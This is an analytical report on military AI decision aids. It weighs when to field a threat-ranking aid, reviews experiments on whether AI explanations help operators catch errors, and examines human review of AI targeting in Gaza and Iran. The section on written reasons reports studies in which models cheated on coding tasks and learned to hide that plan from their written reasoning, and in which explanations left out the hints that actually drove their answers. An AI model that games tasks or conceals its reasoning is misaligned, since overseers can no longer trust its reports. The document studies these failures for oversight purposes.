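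*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*.

Waiting a year for test results means two hits, so fielding now is better only if *q*, the probability that the aid is good, is above 2/3. Supporters of early fielding would object that crews won't keep using a bad aid for a year. If crews recognise a bad aid after six months and switch it off, it leads to three hits instead of four, and *q* only needs to be above 1/2.

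The fleet also has to consider civilians. Suppose a bad aid leads on average to 0.1 additional airliners shot down before the crews switch it off, and someone considers one such loss as bad as *k* missile hits on warships. Fielding now is then better if

*q* > (1 + 0.1*k*) / (2 + 0.1*k*).

| Assumption | How likely the aid must be to be good |
|---|---|
| Crews use a bad aid all year, ignoring airliners | 67% |
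| Crews switch it off after six months, ignoring airliners | 50% |
| The same, with an airliner as bad as one hit | 52% |
| The same, with an airliner as bad as ten hits | 67% |

Whether crews would recognise a bad aid within six months and the value of *q* are both questions of fact. Measurements could also settle much of the dispute over how often a model refuses or whether an officer catches wrong recommendations. The number of attacks is a forecast about an adversary, and it matters a great deal because the aid saves no ships in a year without attacks, while a bad one can still bring down an airliner.

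The value of *k* expresses how much danger a navy should accept for its own sailors in order to spare passengers who never agreed to take part. It cannot be measured, so two admirals could agree on every test result and still choose different values.

Other disagreements concern authority or rights. The ICRC would want a person to make the proportionality judgement even if software proved more accurate than any commander. Anthropic would likewise object to mass surveillance even if models were perfect, but it objects to autonomous weapons because it considers today's models too unreliable, and it could drop that objection as they improve. The court case concerns who may act on a claim about reliability when the buyer and the supplier disagree.

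Hegseth's statement that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment makes no distinction between systems, but the result of the calculation depends on the aid. A logistics aid whose mistakes are discovered within a day may be worth fielding on modest evidence. The threat-ranking aid might be worth fielding early in a fleet that is already under attack. On a quiet patrol among airliners, the same fleet could let the aid rank tracks but not propose firing.

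## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

A fleet that lets the aid rank tracks on a quiet patrol relies on its officers to notice when the ranking is wrong. Supporters of on-screen explanations expect them to help officers notice these errors. Researchers have tested this idea many times since 2020, mostly on paid volunteers who guessed incomes or solved puzzles. The results are less favourable than supporters hoped, but the exceptions suggest when explanations do help.

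### Help and persuasion

An explanation helps if it leads an officer to accept more of the aid's right advice and reject more of its wrong advice. If she accepts more of both, the explanation has only made her agree with the aid more often. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The table shows the officer's responses before and after the developers add explanations.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
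|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 60 before, 72 after | 20 before, 8 after |
| Wrong advice (20) | 10 before, 14 after | 10 before, 6 after |

If the operator does the right thing whenever she rejects wrong advice, she makes 70 good decisions without explanations and 78 with them. The explanations appear to help, but she catches fewer of the aid's errors with them. Her total rises only because the aid is usually right. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were right, and she still accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, adding explanations would reduce her good decisions from 55 to 42.

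More generally, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the rise in acceptance of right advice and *w* the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Accuracy changes by

*ar* − (1 − *a*)*w*,

so persuasion pays when *a* > *w* / (*r* + *w*). Here *r* is 15 points and *w* is 20, which puts the break-even point at 57%. The warship's aid could cross that line without any change to its software, since 84% of its flags were right in the exercise and 9% on patrol. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't tell help from persuasion.

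### Confidence scores, highlighted words and mazes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker guessed, saw some information from a model, and then either kept their guess or switched to the model's answer. Half of them saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people. These workers switched more often when the confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence was.

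The workers' trust was calibrated, but this didn't make the final answers more accurate. The workers also had trouble with the cases that were hard for the model. They averaged 65% alone, against the model's 75%, and were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was lowest. An officer who sees that the aid has low confidence in its identification of track 31 gains little if she has no better way to identify it.

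In a second experiment, a bar chart of Shapley values replaced the confidence score and affected neither trust nor accuracy. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In the confidence experiment, Zhang and her colleagues also tested the assumption that the operator knows something the software doesn't, which is part of the case for explanation. Half the workers used a model that they knew lacked marital status, the most informative attribute. This made no clear difference to their trust or their results. But the omission lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, whereas news of a friendly jet with a dead radio could reverse the officer's decision.

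*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because earlier studies had credited explanations with gains in tasks where the AI was far better than its users. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%, so anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their accuracy.

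When accuracy was matched, explanations no longer improved people's decisions. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words the answer was based on were right 88% of the time. No explanation improved accuracy significantly more than the confidence score did on any task, even when a person had selected or written the explanation. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those errors unaided.

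Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues thought that such studies had mostly used explanations that took as much effort to check as doing the task. For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

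In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no detectable difference to how often people followed a wrong answer. In large mazes, which were slow to solve alone, it reduced this substantially (estimate 1.74, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The scale appears to be log-odds, in which case the odds of following a wrong answer fell nearly sixfold. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were hard to trace, and people who got them followed wrong answers more often than those who saw the highlighting. Nobody followed a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. Larger bonuses for correct answers also made people check more.

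A highlighted route through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A Shapley value such as "altitude +35" may describe the model perfectly, but the officer can't use it to establish whether track 31 is a missile. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, explanations should help more with assessing a plan that sends tanks over a bridge, where an engineer can look up the load limit, than with identifying a silent aircraft.

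### The meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference in average performance by the spread among participants, with a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
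| Human with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations from the AI nor displayed confidence scores made a significant difference.

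This is weaker evidence against explanation than it looks. The experiments varied widely, and those with explanations also differed from the others in task, users and software. An average over good and bad explanations could be near zero even if the good ones worked well. The result on relative skill is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In the bird test by Cabrera and colleagues, people scored 81% alone and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%. On fake reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. A navy might therefore gain more by training officers to identify tracks themselves than by improving the aid's explanations.

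### Explanations written by language models

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested whether fluent explanations from language models help people make decisions. In its study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online volunteers predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also read a neutral explanation of it, and others read a mildly or extremely persuasive one.

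Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), also found no gain in accuracy from explaining a model's predictions.

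The most persuasive explanations also led to much slower decisions. Marusich and colleagues displayed the text word by word and started timing only after all of it had appeared, so their figures leave out most of the reading time. For an officer with 140 seconds to decide, the reading would take up some of that time as well.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. With explanations, participants accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. If both changes are real, the formula above gives a gain of about 3 points for this AI, which was right 75% of the time, and a loss of nearly 2 points for an aid that is right 9% of the time.

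Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, but disagreement did not change how much they followed it. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the examples so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Agreement between a ship's sensors is usually informative, so the officer would be wise to give it some weight. But the crew of the *Vincennes* had a military identification code and reports of a descent that seemed to confirm each other, and both were misleading.

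Two other 2026 studies are more encouraging. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of the participants could not solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

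| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, but their table is more favourable to it. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Only the arguments for and against moved both rates in the right direction by more than about a point. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points, but with 25 people in each group, each rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Still, an aid that printed the best case against its own recommendation would be cheap to build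 and worth testing on officers.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far. They gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% of the answers were right. To correct a wrong answer, participants had to reject it and then find the right one.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
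|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations passed both parts of the test. People who read them did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The expert explanations came from Bansal's study, so the newer machine-written ones may simply have been better. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

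The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one test, 27 people's accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%, but their confidence rose. In another test, people who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of its errors, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities, though that difference could be due to chance. A verbal account of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve, whereas a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's wording.

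Confidence scores are quick to read, but displaying them has also had mixed results. They helped Zhang's workers calibrate their trust but did not improve their answers, and showing probabilities did not improve overall accuracy on the LSAT. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which information about a prediction's uncertainty did improve decisions.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

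These acceptance rates don't measure whether the displayed reasons produced the answer. In Turpin's tests with biased examples and Anthropic's tests with planted hints, models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. Readers seem unable to tell when this happens. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others in which people who saw one explanation at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones.

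Users of the leading commercial models usually don't see the original reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A summary can omit a damaging line from the full text. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful displays for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

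Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model which cheated on programming tasks often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without stating its intention. A defence ministry that asked a supplier for reasoning that officers find reassuring could likewise get tidier text from a system with the same faults.

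Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their purposes when a task was so hard that they had to work through it in writing. This suggests that the written steps of a long logistics calculation deserve more confidence than a paragraph justifying a quick classification. A test team could delete or alter a step to see whether the answer changes.

### Experiments on military tasks

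The Army's transparency model, which has levels for the proposal, the reasons for it and its expected outcome, has done better in experiments than most explanations. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had university volunteers direct simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that suggested two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for information the volunteers had, such as the commander's intent. The volunteers became better at accepting sound plans and rejecting unsound ones as the display showed more levels, and their workload and response times did not increase.

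That is close to the case where the officer knows about the friendly jet and the aid doesn't. It also fits the maze results, because a volunteer who could see the agent's assumptions could compare them with the orders. But the researchers planted errors that the available information would reveal. When an aid misjudges a new type of missile, the officer may have no information to check its judgment against.

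Wright and colleagues (2016) found that adding detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. Volunteers guided a simulated convoy while an agent suggested route changes, about two-thirds of which were right. People who saw the agent's reasons followed fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. A third group, who saw the reasons plus further detail, performed worse and followed bad suggestions more often than those who saw only the reasons. Filling a warship's screen with every input could therefore do more harm than showing a single reason.

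Neither experiment used serving operators. The Navy's TADMUS trial did, but its prototype contained no learned model. The Army laboratory's 2026 study drew its participants from a recruitment website. None of these trials tested a learned aid with explanations on serving officers, and none could reproduce a four-hour watch or the knowledge that a mistake would kill people. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at the Army laboratory, lists trust between command staffs and AI among the areas that need research.

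### What the defenders reply

One possible defence of explanations is that the ones tested were poor, though this can't account for all the disappointing results. Bar charts and highlighted words are crude, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people's overall performance improved only when they saw similar past cases, not when the important inputs were highlighted. ChatGPT-5's success on the LSAT also suggests that quality matters. But Bansal's participants gained no significant benefit even from explanations that people had carefully prepared.

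Results from online volunteers may not apply to experts. An air-defence officer knows which reasons for suspecting a track are silly, and Vaccaro's finding on relative skill gives this some support, but the type of participant made no significant difference in the same meta-analysis. Expertise may also make a plausible reason more persuasive, since experts have more ways to fill in its gaps.

I think the reply about checking is the best supported. Explanations helped in large mazes, on LSAT questions and in Mercado's missions, where people could compare the reasons with something else they could see. Palod's participants had much less to compare them with on exam questions they could not solve, and there the benefit was smaller and less certain. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Kim and colleagues. Explanations from a language model can increase people's reliance on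 it, while links to sources, which people can check, can help them reject its wrong answers. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship would probably have found a link to the manifest more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

If that is right, a buyer would be better off asking whether an officer can find an error faster with what the aid shows than without it, rather than whether the aid explains itself. For track 31, the aid might show a plot of the aircraft's height over the last minute, the age of the air plan and the time of the last identification query. These are facts about the aircraft and the evidence, and some would be useful even if the aid had no learned model.

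### A trial that could settle it

A navy could test this with serving air-defence officers in a simulator, using one frozen model and the real 140-second limit. Each officer would see the recommendation alone or with one of three additions: a confidence score, one or two reasons taken from the model, or evidence the officer could check. Some of the officers shown reasons should receive false ones. If false reasons raised acceptance as much as true ones, the officers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

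The wrong recommendations would have to include both errors the officer could catch using other information and errors the officer couldn't, and testers should report results for each kind separately. They would count how often the officer accepts right advice, rejects wrong advice, and makes a new mistake after rejecting advice. They would also measure workload and time each decision from when the recommendation appears, so that reading time is included.

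The trial would need to be far larger than most military experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejection of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, testers need about 390 wrong recommendations for each display. If each officer sees eight of them, and responses from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to about 660, or 83 officers per display and more than 330 in all. Having each officer use several displays in random order would reduce the number of officers needed. If a tenth of the advice is wrong, each officer would have to review 80 recommendations to see eight errors, which would take several hours. Making errors more common would shorten the session, but officers who expect frequent errors may check more carefully than they would at sea.

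## Whether human review catches errors at operational speed

Unlike an officer watching track 31, who has one urgent decision, staff who review targets for planned strikes work through a queue, so the next case is waiting even when none is urgent. American and Israeli commanders respond to concerns about machine-learned decision aids by saying that a person makes the final decision. How reassuring this is depends on how often that person notices the aid's errors.

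### What a reviewer needs

If a decision aid proposes striking a building as an ammunition store, the reviewer needs time to look beyond the proposal. She also needs information that did not come through the aid, such as a recent photograph, because comparing the proposal with the data it was based on will usually confirm it. She has to know enough about ammunition stores to tell one from a warehouse or a school.

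The reviewer also has to be free to reject targets. If her commander expects 200 approvals by evening and asks for written reasons only for rejections, she will soon learn that approving causes her less trouble.

Reviewers need time, current information and the authority to refuse, and more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. A reviewer could study an outdated photograph for an hour without learning that a school has since opened in the building. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were free to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide and no wider air picture.

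### From 1,000 cases a day to 5,000

By Katrina Manson's figures, Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day before language models to 5,000 afterwards, which gives an idea of how quickly reviewers can run out of time. The rest of this example is invented.

Twenty reviewers each working one 12-hour shift a day without breaks have 20 × 12 × 3,600 = 864,000 seconds for review. That allows 864 seconds (more than 14 minutes) per case at 1,000 cases a day, and about 173 seconds at 5,000.

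If 5% of the 5,000 cases are wrong and review catches 60% of those, it catches 150 errors and misses 100. At the same rates, it would miss 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors passed per day, 1,000 cases | Errors passed per day, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 25 |
| 60% | 20 | 100 |
| 30% | 35 | 175 |
| 10% | 45 | 225 |

Even if reviewers catch the same share of errors in three minutes as they did in 14, the number they miss rises fivefold. To keep that number at 20 a day, they would have to catch 92% of the errors in a fifth of the time.

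A catch rate alone can also be misleading. A reviewer who rejected 60% of all cases at random would catch 60% of the errors but would wrongly reject 2,850 of the 4,750 sound recommendations.

Maven's capacity is not the same as the number of cases people actually review. According to the official figure, forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If the hypothetical team reviewed only those targets, it would have 42 minutes for each. Calculating the actual time per case would require knowing how many people review targets and how many candidates they see for each one struck.

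One of Manson's interviews suggests that growing trust, as well as time pressure, can weaken human review. According to GZERO Media, she describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came to accept the system, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. That is one man's experience, but it resembles the earlier example in which operators checked less as their trust grew.

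### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

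People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% as familiarity grew, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge of AI are the most overconfident about what it can do.

Those percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias itself. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves and little basis for overruling anyone, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

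Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI.

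The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for this difference in skill. This is encouraging evidence that military education helps, but the comparison can't prove that education was the cause, because selection for West Point could explain some of the gap.

Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, which is safe only if the programme office makes such claims honestly.

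The same study reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to follow software, was far more common than automation bias. I doubt the figures can support this conclusion. The 516 cadet trials are close to the number expected if the count included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If it did, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting right advice, because the study defines following advice as switching to it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

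Two features of these experiments probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas a targeter usually sees the machine's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants had not come to trust it over months of good recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

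People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even without a machine's advice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task like screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose decision aid is wrong in 5% of cases is closer to the second situation than the first.

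Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, even though the radiologists could see the whole image.

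### Israeli and Australian personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by contrast, found no evidence of automation bias in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and tested its effect on participants' decisions. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

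The study is valuable because its participants and software are much closer to real targeting than those in experiments where volunteers guess incomes. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that reviewers catch mistakes. If they approved 80% of bad targets from human analysts and 70% from the algorithm, they would prefer human sources and still approve most of the algorithm's errors.

Added information has an ambiguous effect for a similar reason. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. Lower aversion may lead to more approvals, but that is an improvement only if most of the extra approvals are sound.

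In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to fire a remote weapon. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the officers chose correctly. The researchers, who had told the officers that labels could be wrong, think the officers relied on what they saw for themselves.

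Relying on their own eyes served the officers poorly in one series of clips, in which the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, as they appear to, then in the higher-resolution clips the officers made the right choice about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% with the camera. Most would therefore have shot someone holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes. There is no sign that it did, though with 81 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

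These studies don't support the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They also don't show how well a serving reviewer catches errors on the 200th case of the day, when the aid has been right all week.

### Gaza and the disputed 20 seconds

Israel has used at least two such aids in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and equipment as targets, while Lavender deals with people. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them. Before that, the division had found about 50 a year in Gaza.

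The most serious allegations come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, which shared the testimony with the *Guardian*. They said that Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants, and that the military approved its wide use after a sample check found it 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were listed by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

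The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. Sharma writes in the *Journal of Defence Studies* that the military describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and that a definite account of how it works is hard to find. The military also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, states the Israeli principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, and lists automation bias among the challenges.

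Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* article from December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Their claim appears in a footnote and rests on one newspaper investigation, so it doesn't settle the matter.

The two explanations may be compatible. At 20 seconds each, 60 cases take 20 minutes, so the reviews alone would not have filled the officer's shift, though he may have had other duties. Another officer said that a junior militant did not justify much staff time in wartime, and that the software's margin of error was accepted. If both officers are right, somebody had decided how much checking a junior suspect was worth, and faster computers or more reviewers would not have changed that decision.

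### Iran, Minab and the September hearing

American officials have openly described using AI to speed up operations against Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying on 11 March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing Manson's reporting, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes.

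Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recall a demonstration in which 20 people using Maven matched the targeting work that a team of 2,000 did in 2003. Most of the 2,000 were presumably moving and formatting information, which software does better. But some must have been in a position to notice that a location looked wrong, and a team of 20 has fewer such people.

Cooper's statement establishes official policy, but it doesn't give the number of recommendations that reviewers rejected or the number of approved ones that were wrong. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a catch rate for the Iran campaign.

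The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, has become the main example in this argument. The two published accounts described earlier disagree about whether to blame unconnected databases or the people who should have checked the target, but neither attributes the error to a recommendation from a learned model. If the note identifying the building as a school sat in a database that reviewers couldn't see, they lacked independent information, and an extra ten minutes with the target file would not have helped them.

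An inquiry into AI's role at Minab would have to establish who or what first put the building on a target list, whether a model had scored it, when someone last checked the site, and what the approving officer's screen showed. Without those answers, the case is poor evidence either of automation bias or that software was not involved.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The invented example supports their concern about pace, but so far the public record contains much more testimony about nominal review than measurement of it.

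### The case for faster processing

People also choose wrong targets without machine learning, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, so defenders of decision aids can fairly ask for human review of an aid's output to be compared with the process it replaced rather than with perfection.

They can also argue that faster processing gives people more time for difficult decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", AI would take over technical detail and let users spend more time on choices such as whether a strike complies with the law. Suppose the invented team tried this by having the aid sort its 5,000 cases into 4,500 easy ones and 500 hard ones. If reviewers gave each easy case one minute, they would have 594,000 seconds left for the hard ones. That is about 20 minutes each, which is more than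 each case received when there were only 1,000.

Whether this reduces errors depends on where the errors are. In a hypothetical case, reviewers catch 20% of errors in a one-minute check and 90% in a 20-minute check.

| Of the 250 errors, how many are in the hard pile | Errors passed per day |
|---|---|
| 200 | 60 |
| 143 | about 100 |
| 50 | 165 |

Sorting cases by difficulty catches more errors than giving every case equal time only if the hard pile contains more than about 57% of the errors. An aid that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong could meet that threshold. But if an aid is confident in its mistakes, as the threat-ranking aid was with the slow drone, most of them would go to the easy pile, where each case gets one minute of review. A navy or army could estimate how many errors end up there by reviewing a random sample of easy cases for the full 20 minutes.

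A lower error rate can also hide a rise in the number of errors. Suppose an unaided team finds 100 targets a day and 5 are wrong, a rate of 5%. In the 5,000-case example, if reviewers reject no sound cases, they approve 4,850, of which 100 are wrong, a rate of about 2%. The aid has more than halved the error rate, but if forces attacked every approved target, it would also have multiplied wrong strikes by 20. The lower rate would mean fewer wrong strikes if the number of attacks stayed the same, but commanders who have more targets may attack more.

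Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. A decision aid that supplies targets faster removes this practical limit. Shereshevsky regards the loss of that limit as the deeper danger. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would not restore it, because each approved target would be lawful. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky says it remains an open question whether armies would have caused much less destruction without the software.

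### Making review more than a signature

**Seeded test cases.** A supervisor can slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers get right. If each of the 20 reviewers receives five wrong cases a day among 250 real ones, the team produces 100 daily results. At a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points after a day and 4 after a week. The added cases reduce the time available for each real case by a little over three seconds. For one reviewer, a week's 35 results leave a margin of about 16 points, which is too wide to judge individuals fairly.

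Seeded errors have to resemble real mistakes. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision aids for medical emergencies, each participant saw nine right recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers put the wrong ones in borderline cases to make them realistic, and included enough to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. A military version should also include sound cases, to expose reviewers who simply reject more. Above all, engineers must make it impossible for an approved test case to reach the guns. Keeping test cases on a separate server would be safer than labeling them, since someone might remove the label.

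Wolfe's result suggests that seeding errors might improve detection as well as measure it, because errors would become less rare. This inference comes from image searches, though, so an army would have to test it on targeting staff.

Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of the 250 daily errors would together miss 16%, or 40 a day instead of 100. With the same staff, however, each would have about 86 seconds per case instead of 173. If their individual catch rates fell below 37%, the pair would catch fewer errors than one reviewer with the full 173 seconds. If 100 of the errors came from an outdated record that everyone consults, adding reviewers who use that record would not reduce the number missed below 100. It is probably better to spend money on an independent source, such as a new photograph, than on a second reviewer.

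Reviewers can also make their judgements somewhat more independent by recording them before they see the aid's. The aircraft experiments used this method. In routine use, applying it to a random sample of cases would take the least effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice on meals, by requiring them to answer first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. This is the best direct evidence for a forced delay, but it comes from about 200 online volunteers.

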